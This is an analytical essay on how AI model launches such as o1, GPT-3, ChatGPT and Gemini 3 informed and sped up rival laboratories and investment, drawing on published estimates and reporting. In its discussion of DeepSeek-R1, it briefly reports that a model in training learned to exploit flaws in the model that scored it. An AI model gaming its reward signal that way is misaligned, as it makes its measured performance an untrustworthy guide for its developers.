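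o1's API also gave away something simpler. OpenAI charged customers for the hidden reasoning tokens, so the bill showed them roughly how long the model had reasoned. The reasoning itself was much more sensitive. Interconnects reported that OpenAI was sending cease-and-desist emails to users who tried to extract it. OpenAI had already told everyone that it used reinforcement learning, so it evidently thought rivals could gain more from the text, which they might have used for distillation.

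### How good the guesses about o1 were

Many outsiders published theories about o1 in late 2024, and DeepSeek described a working method in January 2025, so we can check how good the theories were.

Nathan Lambert, who led the later stages of model training at the research institute AI2, published *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* in his publication Interconnects soon after the model's launch. He guessed that OpenAI had trained o1 with a process reward model, which scores every step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer. He also thought that o1 searched while answering, by writing several candidates for each step, rating them and continuing from a good one.

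Part of the argument that o1 used search came from its price. o1-preview cost $60 per million output tokens, four times as much as GPT-4o at the time. Lambert thought o1 was no larger than GPT-4o, so he reasoned that the higher price had to cover extra computation, such as candidate steps that the user never saw. But OpenAI could also have been charging a high margin on a product with no direct competitor. The chart of accuracy against test-time compute also seemed to point to search, since it suggested that OpenAI could control how widely the model searched.

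People also had reason to expect search, because rumours about the project had mentioned it for almost a year. Sequoia Capital's interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* introduced o1 as a merger of language models with "AlphaGo-style deep reinforcement learning". AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, is famous for exploring a tree of possible moves. An OpenAI representative had told developers that o1 was a "model" and "not a system", but Lambert suspected that this description was incomplete.

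Rush and Ritter, in *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, set out four possible explanations of how OpenAI trained o1. It might have trained on only the attempts that reached a right answer, scored each step, used tree search during training, or trained on chains of reasoning in which the model makes mistakes and then corrects them. According to the primer, Rush thought something involving scores for each step was most likely. In December 2024, *Scaling of Search and Learning* offered a roadmap for reproducing o1, with search as one of its four components.

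By then Lambert had changed his mind. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, from early December 2024, argues that o1 simply writes one long chain of thought, and that OpenAI trained it mainly by rewarding final answers that could be checked. Rush's lecture had helped by laying out the alternatives. Lambert also had evidence from training Tülu 3, an open model, on checkable answers. When the team trained it for longer than was useful, the model began writing things like "wait, let me check that" several times in one answer. OpenAI could also have produced its famous chart without a setting for answer length, by sampling many answers from one model, sorting them by length and plotting accuracy against length.

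The *DeepSeek-R1* paper fits the December theory much better than the September one. DeepSeek scored reasoning tasks only on final answers and format. After further stages of training, the finished model scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, against 79.2% for o1. DeepSeek had also tried and abandoned both of Lambert's original ideas, step-by-step rewards and tree search.

DeepSeek had trouble with step-by-step rewards because it was hard to define a step in general reasoning and judge whether it was correct. Human labelling was too slow to scale up, and automatic labelling might not be good enough. The model being trained also learned to exploit flaws in the model that scored it, and retraining the scoring model took more computation. Tree search failed partly because a language model has far more possible continuations than a chess player has moves. When DeepSeek limited how far each branch could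 grow, the search could get stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also relied on a second model to judge unfinished answers, and DeepSeek found it hard to train one good enough for the system to keep improving.

None of this proves how OpenAI built o1, since two laboratories can reach similar results by different methods. OpenAI's statement that o1 was a single model counts against an elaborate search at answering time, but OpenAI could still have used step-by-step rewards in training. In December, Lambert still thought it might have used such rewards to create early examples. DeepSeek warned that its failures didn't show the methods could never work. Later results are mixed. *DeepSearch* (2025) put tree search back into reinforcement learning with checkable answers. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) found that search guided by step-by-step scores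 did no better than writing several complete answers and picking the best, and used more computation.

The o1 post also didn't say how large a model the method needed, which could have misled even a rival with the right theory. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. These models made no meaningful progress on the AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Large gains came only when DeepSeek moved to models of 32 billion parameters and more. A laboratory that tested OpenAI's hint on a small model could easily have decided that the hint was wrong. A rough size estimate would have been useful. Erdil's figure for GPT-4o, even if off by a factor of two, suggested that OpenAI was working with much larger models.

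### When hints shorten the search

In the earlier example of four equally promising approaches, a hint that ruled out two dead ends cut the average search from 15 months to 9. If the laboratory misreads the launch and tries those two dead ends first, it finishes after 18 or 24 months, an average of 21. The mistake adds six months to the average search, as much time as the good hint would have saved.

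OpenAI's plain statements about o1 were reliable. Outsiders made mistakes when they guessed at what it hadn't said, especially when they looked for a technical reason for a price that might have had a commercial one. Some also seem to have expected a sophisticated explanation because of AlphaGo. In his December post, Lambert blames OpenAI for encouraging the idea of search, but there is little evidence that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone. One reader replied that believing what OpenAI said had led to the simpler theory from the start.

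A hint probably helps most when a rival can test it easily. Lambert's team had a model it could train on checkable answers, and the results were more useful than another close reading of the announcement. Sora's hints were also easy to test because they pointed to published components. Hints about what a model does when it answers are harder to use if the developer hides the model's reasoning, because many designs can produce the same visible behaviour.

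### Disclosure since 2024

DeepSeek-R1, published in January 2025, was much more open and included an account of what had failed. Leading American companies have generally not followed its example. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, an interview about the successor to Sora, OpenAI's researchers again described diffusion transformers and patches of space and time. They explained that generating a whole clip at once avoids the loss of quality that builds up when a model generates video frame by frame. This helps explain why the approach works, but a rival could have learned the approach from the 2024 report.

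Developers seem to be releasing less information about the scale of their training runs. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed the training run for xAI's Grok 4, released a year earlier, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. Epoch AI also estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers have therefore probably carried out larger runs without releasing enough information for outsiders to estimate their size.

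Mythos Preview left rivals with fewer of the usual sources, because most couldn't buy access and so couldn't measure its speed or study its outputs. Founder Park, a Chinese publication for entrepreneurs that ChinaTalk also translated, argued that if companies stop offering their best models to the public, trailing laboratories will lose the chance to distil them and find it increasingly hard even to learn how they work.

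## GPT-3: an estimate of how far one model brought rivals forward

Hardly anyone has tried to measure how much a real launch sped up rivals. The most explicit attempt is *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a series of reports that Ben Cottier wrote for the research organisation Rethink Priorities in 2022. It concerns GPT-3, which OpenAI made public in May 2020. Cottier did most of the research before ChatGPT came out, so the study describes an earlier period.

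GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2. It could pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, an ability called few-shot learning. OpenAI published the model's architecture and training settings but not its weights. A paper on "scaling laws" had already shown in January 2020 that language models get predictably better at predicting text as developers add data, parameters and computation. GPT-3 showed that this improvement also brought useful abilities.

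Cottier spent about 500 hours on the project. He wrote case studies of nine language models, including GPT-3, and built a database of their training dates, computation, cost, team sizes and what their developers published. He also interviewed or emailed about 30 people, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models. Seven of the nine models met his definition of "GPT-3-like", which required at least 10^23 arithmetic operations of training, about a third of what GPT-3 used.

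| Event | Date | Time after GPT-3's publication |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind finishes training Gopher, a better model, without announcing it | December 2020 | 7 months |
| The South Korean company Naver announces HyperCLOVA | May 2021 | 12 months |
| DeepMind publishes Gopher | December 2021 | 18 months |
| Google announces PaLM | April 2022 | 22 months |
| Meta releases OPT-175B, a deliberate attempt to replicate GPT-3 | May 2022 | 23 months |

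DeepMind's follower lag was therefore 7 months if measured to when it finished Gopher, or 18 months if measured to when it announced the model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a policy paper on how quickly AI capabilities spread, uses the 7-month figure. Neither figure measures the counterfactual acceleration, which is how much sooner DeepMind finished Gopher because of GPT-3, since DeepMind may already have planned to finish it in December 2020.

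### How early was GPT-3?

Cottier first asked when people in the field would have expected a model like GPT-3, going by what they knew just before it appeared. He made three estimates and averaged them.

For the first, Cottier used data from Epoch AI, whose *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) compiled the training computation of more than 120 models. He left GPT-3 out, extended the trend line and calculated when it would reach GPT-3's level. The trend for language models, which rose about sixfold a year, reached that level in October 2021, 17 months after GPT-3 appeared. Four other ways of drawing the line gave 9, 22, 33 and 75 months. Cottier gave most weight to the 17-month figure, and the weighted average was about 25 months.

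That is probably too late, because the trend describes an average notable model and GPT-3 used an exceptional amount of computation. Cottier noticed that language models using about ten times more computation than the trend were common, so his second estimate was the date when the trend would reach a tenth of GPT-3's computation. That date was late July 2020, only 2 months after publication. He considered this method less rigorous but closer to what he wanted to know, and gave it half the total weight.

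The third estimate came from a researcher who had trained large language models at an AI safety laboratory. The researcher told Cottier that GPT-3 "probably pushed other labs in this direction about a year earlier".

| Estimate | Months early | Weight | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average compute trend | 25 | 30% | 7.5 |
| Upper range of the trend | 2 | 50% | 1.0 |
| One researcher's judgement | 12 | 20% | 2.4 |
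| Combined | | | 10.9 |

Cottier estimated that GPT-3 came about 11 months early, with a 90% confidence interval of 5 to 17 months. He thought the main reason was OpenAI's willingness to spend so much on computation.

The interval looks too narrow. Two of the three estimates, 25 months and 2 months, fall outside it. Cottier allowed roughly ten months either side of each estimate, based on the standard deviation of the trend-line results without the 75-month one. One standard deviation either side normally covers about 68% of cases, not the 90% this interval is meant to cover. He then averaged the estimates and reduced the ten months to six, which assumes that their errors are independent. Cottier acknowledged that the first two estimates share data and that the true interval should probably be wider. If all three errors went in the same direction, the interval would run from 1 to 21 months.

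The central figure also depends heavily on the choice of weights. Swapping the weights on the first two estimates would raise it from 11 months to more than 15. Dropping the 75-month result from the average, as Cottier did when he calculated the spread, would lower it to about 9.

### From an early model to faster rivals

A model can arrive early without speeding up its rivals, so Cottier used the 11 months only as a starting point for estimating how far knowledge of GPT-3 had brought forward DeepMind's and Google's work on scaling up language models. His best guess was six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. By that estimate, without GPT-3 DeepMind would have finished training Gopher around June 2021, with a range of January 2021 to June 2022.

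Geoffrey Irving, the Gopher paper's last-named author, gave Cottier the most direct evidence. Irving had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, and said that people at DeepMind started scaling up language models soon afterwards, months before OpenAI published GPT-3. But he said GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". So GPT-3 didn't cause DeepMind to start this work, but it may well have sped it up. Irving did not say by how much, or whether the push came from the paper, the later publicity or something people at DeepMind had heard earlier.

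Cottier also cited as support the researcher who had said "about a year", but that remark had already gone into the 11-month estimate, so Cottier counted it twice. By contrast, Iulia Turc, a former Google software engineer who had worked with language models, found GPT-3 impressive as engineering but not surprising. Turc thought Google clearly had the resources to build such a model first, but didn't know whether it would have prioritized it.

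Cottier made two adjustments without a formula. He put his estimate below 11 months partly because of Turc's view and partly because large laboratories had been getting more interested in pretrained language models since 2018. He widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about what DeepMind and Google had been planning.

The case that GPT-3 changed rivals' minds is stronger than the case for any particular estimate of how many months it brought them forward. Rethink Priorities concluded that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power, and lacked only the insight that such models were useful and improved predictably with scale, like the capable but doubtful laboratory in the investment example. According to *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, an essay by a former DeepMind researcher, the company did have the skills and resources, but in 2019 it was not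 at all clear that training on internet text would produce such remarkable abilities. The project also had no obvious endpoint, unlike Go or protein folding, and was unlikely to appeal to an organisation that prized papers in elite academic venues.

DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis has since described having such doubts. In UX Magazine's *The Infinity Machine*, an excerpt from a 2026 book by Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis says he had thought an AI system would need to act in the world to understand it. He would have expected a model trained on trillions of words to turn out badly. These conversations took place after ChatGPT's release, so they don't show which model changed his mind. Google engineers Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, credited GPT-3 with first showing that large language models could do few-shot learning.

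Unlike Turc, *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay about GPT-3, reports that most observers were surprised when such a huge increase in size kept improving performance. Both accounts can be true if specialists at Google were less surprised than everyone else. In that case, GPT-3 may have mattered most because it gave those specialists an argument to take to the people who controlled the budget.

### When people noticed

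OpenAI tried to avoid attention by writing a dull paper and publishing it on 28 May 2020 without the blog post that usually accompanied its major results. This worked for about six weeks. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their eventual peak until 11 July, then rose sharply and peaked in the week of 19–25 July.

In July, early users of the API began posting demonstrations on Twitter. For *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a thesis that Cottier drew on, Shevlane collected about 63,000 tweets mentioning GPT-3 from 12 to 22 July. The number rose from almost none to about 900 every three hours. The most popular tweets showed GPT-3 writing working computer code, which was much easier to appreciate than the tables in the paper. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that quiet communication has only a limited effect on acceleration when people can try the new capabilities themselves.

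Specialists at rival laboratories had been able to read the paper since May, so they probably learned little about feasibility from the July demonstrations. Executives and investors may have learned much more, including that people wanted to use GPT-3. Cottier could not determine whether the paper, the publicity or inside knowledge prompted DeepMind and Google to act.

Even so, he ranked publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the most important accelerating factor in his case studies, ahead of sponsored computing power and open-source training tools. He called a factor accelerating if it made development easier or more likely but wasn't essential. The ranking is a judgement, and the three factors helped different developers. Publicity could prompt companies to act if they already had everything else they needed, while sponsorship helped developers that lacked resources, such as the independent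 research group EleutherAI, which got free computing from the cloud company CoreWeave, and the BigScience collaboration, which trained its BLOOM model on a French supercomputer with €3 million from public research agencies.

Computing power was the main obstacle to replicating GPT-3. Cottier estimated that the final training run cost $12 million and the whole project about $49 million, including experiments and failed attempts. EleutherAI tried to replicate GPT-3 using training settings from OpenAI's paper, but its best model was trained with only about a sixth of the computation and was clearly weaker.

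GPT-2 is a useful comparison because OpenAI published its basic method too and initially held back the largest version. Reproducing it cost about $25,000 to $50,000 in computing. Shevlane estimates that a malicious actor could have downloaded a similar model after about four to seven months. Meta took 23 months to release a model roughly comparable to GPT-3, and then only to researchers it approved. In both cases anyone could see that the model worked, but replicating GPT-3 cost far more.

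### Diffusion cascades

Cottier also introduced the idea of a diffusion cascade, in which a developer keeps a model closed but others trying to catch up publish tools, data and partial results. Each publication makes the next attempt easier, until somebody reproduces the model.

OpenAI did not publish the software it used to train GPT-3. Researchers at Nvidia filled much of that gap with Megatron-LM, a set of free tools for training large models across many chips, and both EleutherAI and Meta used its code. EleutherAI also released the Pile, a large collection of training text, and Meta used part of it to train OPT-175B. Cottier rated specialised software as the most important driver of such cascades, followed by details that build up across many research papers, then open datasets and smaller open models.

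The slower developers gained the most. Cottier guessed that access to GPT-3's training code would have saved EleutherAI two months but Meta only two weeks. He doubted that open tools had helped Google or DeepMind much, since they had their own.

Cascades make it harder to say where a demonstration effect ends. If GPT-3's success led Nvidia to publish better tools sooner, and those tools then helped Meta, the demonstration partly explains Meta's speed, even though Meta directly used a published method.

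### How far to trust the six months

GPT-3 is a poor test of how much rivals gain from knowing only that a model exists, because OpenAI published so much about it. Cottier estimates that disclosing all the training settings for such a model saves a replicator about 8% of its computing costs. He argues, plausibly, that DeepMind and Google had little need for such details. He says they lacked the insight that scaling works predictably, but much of that insight came from measurements in published papers. A rival that had only heard that GPT-3 existed would have had less reason to spend millions.

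Cottier's case against parallel discovery also has a gap, because it assumes that laboratories announce models soon after training them. Nobody announced a model comparable to GPT-3 for a year after its release, and building one takes less than a year, so he inferred that the rival projects had probably started after GPT-3 came out. But DeepMind kept Gopher unpublished for a year after training it, and another laboratory could have done the same.

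The main weakness of the six-month figure is that it rests on three people's recollections and an extrapolated trend. None of the three described how DeepMind's or Google's leaders had decided what to fund. Cottier acknowledged that many of his conclusions rested more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence. The estimate gives reasonable grounds for thinking that GPT-3 sped up two well-equipped rivals by some months, but it is too imprecise to distinguish a speedup of a few weeks from one of more than a year.

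Later work hasn't confirmed this estimate, and nobody seems to have published a new one for GPT-3. Cottier revised a related finding in January 2023, adding that OPT-175B was very likely significantly worse than GPT-3. The estimate of 23 months for an openly released model to match GPT-3 is therefore probably too short. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* found that the largest language models caught up with the largest AI models of any kind in training compute around mid-2020, after which their compute grew more slowly. This fits with GPT-3 having been a large jump, but doesn't show what rivals would have done without it.

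*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) examines which kinds of actor a developer delays by withholding a model's weights. It recommends recording separate dates for when a developer announces a model, offers access to it and releases its weights, and for when particular actors can run it. Separate dates would help with cases like GPT-3, where DeepMind and Meta followed at such different speeds. But the paper is about access to models, while Cottier's six-month estimate is about the effect of knowing that a model exists.

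Repeating Cottier's study on a recent model would be difficult. The developers of all nine models he studied had published their architectures and training settings. He gave a 70% chance that the leading laboratories would become more secretive, and they have. A launch like o1's is a cleaner test of what rivals do when they know little more than that something is possible and have a hint of how it was done, but outsiders have much less information about when those rivals began.

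## ChatGPT and the redirection of rival firms and capital

Rivals had learned something about the technology from GPT-3, and they learned more about the market from ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. *OpenAI’s ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution* (Carpenter, 2022) reported that ChatGPT had more than 1 million users within six days, and *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* (Thompson, 2022) gives 100 million within two months. Several rivals already had comparable chatbots but had not known that the public would take to one.

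### The models that already existed

OpenAI wrote in its launch post that it had fine-tuned ChatGPT from a GPT-3.5 model that finished training in early 2022. Fine-tuning means further training an already trained model on a smaller set of examples, which here included conversations. Jan Leike, a researcher on the project, says in MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023) that the same basic models had been available through the API for almost a year. His colleague John Schulman says that standard benchmarks showed little difference in raw ability between those models and ChatGPT, but that ChatGPT was easier to use.

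A rival that had tested OpenAI's API closely would therefore have learned little about feasibility from the launch. Others may have learned more, because OpenAI had not announced GPT-3.5 before then (AIwire, 2022). The launch also revealed a little about how to build such a system, by showing how much a modest amount of conversational training could improve a model already on sale.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in *An important next step on our AI journey* (February 2023) that the company had unveiled the abilities of its conversational model, LaMDA, two years earlier. Grant and Metz wrote in the New York Times in December 2022 that LaMDA could rival ChatGPT. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, also had a chatbot, Claude. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company trained the first version in spring 2022 and used it for safety research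 instead of releasing it.

OpenAI had not expected ChatGPT to be a hit. Willison (2025) quotes a Forbes report that the company decided in autumn 2022 to shelve the chatbot and work on tools for particular fields. It returned to the chatbot in November, after those tools failed to catch on internally. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recalled that the company had kept urging developers to build a chat product on its API and that nobody quite did. Developers have said that OpenAI's rules long prohibited most of the interesting uses of chatbots. If so, the absence of a popular chatbot before November 2022 was poor evidence about what people wanted.

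### How five companies responded

| Company | What it had before the launch | Response | Days after the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | LaMDA, unveiled in 2021 | Announces Bard on 6 February 2023 and opens it to the US and British public on 21 March | 68 and 111 |
| Microsoft | A partnership with OpenAI since 2019 | Launches a chatbot in its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023 | 69 |
| Meta | OPT-175B and a public chatbot, BlenderBot 3 | Creates a product group for generative AI on 27 February 2023 | 89 |
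| Anthropic | Claude, trained in spring 2022 | Releases Claude on 14 March 2023 | 104 |
| Baidu | Ernie language models since 2019 | Unveils Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 | 106 |

A company that has its data, chips and staff in place can train a large language model in weeks, but assembling these takes much longer. Gaps of 10 to 16 weeks therefore suggest that these companies were mostly turning existing models into products. Such short gaps are evidence that the companies discovered the technology in parallel and reacted strongly to the news about demand.

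Google's management declared a "code red" in December 2022. Grant and Metz report that Pichai upended the work of numerous groups, and that Google reassigned staff from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to new AI products. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had left their daily roles in 2019. They came back to review the company's AI strategy and approved plans for chatbot features in search, according to ETCentric's *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI Search*. But Google's new chatbot, Bard, ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, a model the company already had.

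Pichai has estimated how much ChatGPT sped Google up. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, quotes him as saying that in a different world Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He was in a position to know, but he was speaking almost three years later and had an interest in making OpenAI's lead look small.

Before ChatGPT, Google had good reasons to delay releasing a chatbot. One that invented facts could hurt its reputation, and one that answered questions directly could reduce clicks on the advertisements that brought in over 80% of its revenue. Once a competitor had launched a popular chatbot, waiting no longer protected that business. In the earlier investment example, a laboratory with a 90% chance of building a $1.5bn product for $1.5bn expects to lose money. If the product would also save $0.5bn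 of existing business from a competitor, it is worth $2bn to the company, and the expected payoff of 0.9 × $2bn = $1.8bn exceeds the cost. So a rival's launch can push an established company to invest even if the company learns nothing about feasibility and doesn't expect the new product to pay for itself.

On 20 April 2023 Google announced it would merge its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, under Demis Hassabis. Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025), in *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race*, write that Hassabis redoubled work on language models. By December 2023 Google's first Gemini model matched ChatGPT on several benchmarks. The merger probably mattered more than Bard, because it could speed up Google's later models as well as a single product. Google might eventually have merged the groups anyway, since they were competing for the same chips.

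Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI in January 2023, reportedly worth $10bn. Newspapers had reported talks about further investment in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release. GeekWire's coverage of a 2026 trial over OpenAI's history lists earlier milestones, including a partnership in 2019 and an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in 2020. ChatGPT may have affected the size or terms of the 2023 deal, but it didn't start the relationship.

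Planning documents from early 2023, which came out at the same trial, show that Microsoft was aiming for a return of $92bn on a total investment of about $13bn in OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). If failure would have returned nothing, and ignoring the years of waiting, the investment would break even at a 14% chance of success.

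The new Bing ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training in August 2022, and Microsoft had been testing an earlier Bing chatbot since late 2020. ChatGPT could have sped up the new Bing's launch by some weeks or months.

Meta published LLaMA, a family of language models, three days before Mark Zuckerberg announced a new group combining generative AI teams from across the company. Meta trained the models between December 2022 and February 2023. It may have done so in response to ChatGPT, but the timing is also consistent with its existing research programme, which had produced OPT-175B in May 2022. The reorganisation is better evidence that Meta changed direction. Its BlenderBot 3 chatbot, open to the US public since August 2022, had attracted a far smaller audience than ChatGPT, so Meta had some reason to doubt that people wanted a chatbot.

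**Baidu and other Chinese companies.** Baidu announced its plans for a chatbot on 7 February 2023, the day after Google announced Bard. It presented Ernie Bot in March with recorded demonstrations, and its shares fell the same day. Baidu had published a 260-billion-parameter language model in December 2021, so here too only the chat product was new. Alibaba and SenseTime showed chatbots in April, and iFlytek showed one in May. Entrepreneurs also started companies that spring, including Baichuan and Moonshot AI. These startups are better evidence of redirection than a new chatbot from an established laboratory, since they probably had much less work under way before ChatGPT launched.

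Anthropic wrote that it began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the public state of the art was smaller. ChatGPT had narrowed that gap, so it probably led Anthropic to release Claude sooner, but Anthropic had trained the model months before ChatGPT existed.

### Where the money went

On 1 October 2022, two months before ChatGPT's launch, Altman told OpenAI's board in an email that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

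After ChatGPT's release, new efforts could raise money much more easily. Stanford University's AI Index reported $25.2bn of private investment in generative AI in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure, while private investment in AI as a whole fell. A few very large deals, including OpenAI's, made up much of the total. Altman's theory may still have been right about the release he had in mind, because a free model lowers the price competitors can charge, whereas a popular product makes investors think the whole market is worth more.

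Chip orders followed within about six months. Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, reported these sales of data-centre products:

| Quarter | Nvidia's data-centre sales |
|---|---|
| August–October 2022 | $3.8bn |
| November 2022–January 2023 | $3.6bn |
| February–April 2023 | $4.3bn |
| May–July 2023 | $10.3bn |

On 24 May 2023 Nvidia forecast total sales of about $11bn for the quarter that was just beginning. Analysts had expected about $7.2bn. Nvidia's shares rose 24% the next day, and its sales for the quarter came to $13.5bn.

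The big cloud companies' total capital spending (on buildings, chips and other long-lived equipment) took longer to rise. The middle column below comes from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. The last column shows spending if it had continued to grow at its 2020–2022 average of 28% a year.

| Year | Capital spending | Spending if 2020–2022 growth had continued |
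|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $97bn | |
| 2021 | $131bn | |
| 2022 | $159bn | |
| 2023 | $154bn | $204bn |
| 2024 | $241bn | $261bn |
| 2025 | $416bn | $334bn |
| 2026 (partly forecast) | $777bn | $427bn |

Cloud companies' capital spending fell slightly in the first full year after ChatGPT. Amazon's cloud division cut its capital spending in 2023 for the first time, according to the newsletter Platformonomics (2025). In roughly the same year, Nvidia's data-centre sales rose from $15bn to $47.5bn. Cloud companies bought a large part of the chips, so they must have shifted money to AI from other things before their total spending grew.

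Quarterly spending has "ballooned" since ChatGPT's launch, according to John Dinsdale, an analyst at Synergy Research Group quoted by CIO Dive. That is true of the period as a whole, but growth paused in 2023. Epoch AI calculates that the capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle grew by 72% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025. The rate is high partly because Epoch AI starts counting just after GPT-4's release, when spending was low.

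The latest figures are far larger. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at over $210bn in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720–740bn in all of 2026, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. Amazon accounts for about $220bn of the 2026 total and Microsoft for about $170bn. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Microsoft's finance chief as saying that demand still exceeds supply. But Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more cash in the third quarter than their businesses brought in, so they can't keep increasing their budgets at this rate from current income alone.

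### How share prices moved after the launch

Investors also reacted to ChatGPT, and economists have measured part of that reaction. In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) asked which companies' workers did work that generative AI could help with or take over. According to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova, they started with 19,265 job tasks and classed 14% of them as directly exposed. They combined the task scores into a score for each occupation, then scored each company based on its mix of occupations.

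The researchers then compared share prices in the two weeks after the launch. An investor who bought shares in the most exposed fifth of companies and bet against the least exposed fifth would have earned 5%, with any rise or fall in the whole market roughly cancelling out. An earlier version of the study found a return of 0.44% a day, which compounds to about 4.5% over ten trading days (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024). The effect was stronger for companies with more data, and it was separate from any effect of having AI in their products.

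That result supports the view that the launch showed investors how useful the technology was. OpenAI had been selling very similar models for most of the year, yet investors seem to have revalued companies only after ChatGPT let them try one in a chat window. But two weeks is a short period, and other news can affect office-based companies differently from the rest. On the day of the launch, for example, the chair of the US Federal Reserve signalled smaller interest-rate rises, which tend to help technology shares most.

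The study's scope is also narrower than the redirection of capital, because it covers companies that might use generative AI to save labour, while the spending boom came mostly from companies that build it or rent out computers for it. Higher share prices among likely customers could have encouraged that spending, but the study doesn't test this.

### Would the boom have happened anyway?

A sceptic could accept all these dates and still doubt that ChatGPT caused much. Large companies had plenty of money to spend. S&P Global (2026) found that in 2021 S&P 500 companies held cash worth 3.3 times their yearly capital spending, three times the ratio at the peak of the dot-com boom. Anthropic observed in March 2023 that training still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider, which left a lot of room for growth. Google wrote in February 2023 that the largest AI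 computations were already doubling in size every six months. Nvidia had begun shipping a much better AI chip, the H100, in late 2022.

The table of capital spending gives this objection some support. The cloud companies spent $811bn from 2023 to 2025, only $13bn more than the $798bn they would have spent if the growth of 2020–2022 had continued. That gap understates ChatGPT's effect, because the earlier growth included a burst of pandemic building, such as Amazon's warehouses. If spending had instead stayed at its 2022 level, the total would have been $477bn, which is $334bn less than the companies spent. This larger gap overstates the effect, because cloud computing was growing anyway. The actual effect is somewhere between the two, and the annual totals can't narrow it down much.

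The change in what companies bought is harder to explain without news about AI. Their cash reserves explain how they could afford Nvidia's chips, but not why they bought so many more while cutting other spending. Easier supply doesn't explain it either, since buyers in 2023 often had to wait months for an H100. Both the H100's quality and GPT-4 must have contributed to Nvidia's jump in sales. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and showed that the models were still improving quickly.

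The best argument that ChatGPT had a small effect is that another release would soon have revealed the same demand. Google says it was months from launching a chatbot, Microsoft was preparing one, and Anthropic had one ready. OpenAI had also finished training GPT-4. By that argument, ChatGPT brought the boom forward by months, perhaps up to a year. The difference could have been larger, because a launch shows demand only if the public likes the product, and BlenderBot 3 had shown that a well-funded company could release a chatbot to little effect.

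ChatGPT's launch in 2022 therefore seems to explain why money and staff moved to generative AI in early 2023. It seems to explain much less of the 2026 spending level of $720–740bn, because by then companies were responding to several years of revenue, newer models and each other's budgets.

### OpenAI's code red after Gemini 3

Three years after ChatGPT, a Google release had a similar effect on OpenAI. On 18 November 2025 Google launched Gemini 3, which outperformed OpenAI's best model on several benchmarks. On 1 December Altman declared his own "code red" in a memo to staff. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. According to PPC Land, OpenAI postponed advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse. Kahn and colleagues write that the company planned to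 continue the effort for eight weeks.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, reports that OpenAI had been building the model for many months before the release. Outside testers had had it for several weeks, so OpenAI must have largely finished it before Altman's memo. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason for its timing.

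OpenAI learned little about demand from Gemini 3, since ChatGPT already had more than 800 million weekly users. But it may have learned something useful about which technical route to take. Google said that part of the improvement came from pretraining, which surprised people in the industry who thought developers had already got most of what they could from it. Kahn and colleagues also mention rumours that several of OpenAI's large pretraining runs in 2025 had produced models no better than earlier ones. If the rumours were true, Gemini 3 was evidence that OpenAI's own methods were at fault and that pretraining was still worth pursuing. Any resulting change in OpenAI's research would have shown up only in models after GPT-5.2.

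During its code red, Google turned research it had withheld into a product and then reorganised its laboratories. When OpenAI declared its own, it already had the product but was short of computing power, so it moved people and chips from other projects to ChatGPT. That could have sped up ChatGPT's development, but it delayed the agents and advertising income that OpenAI was counting on.

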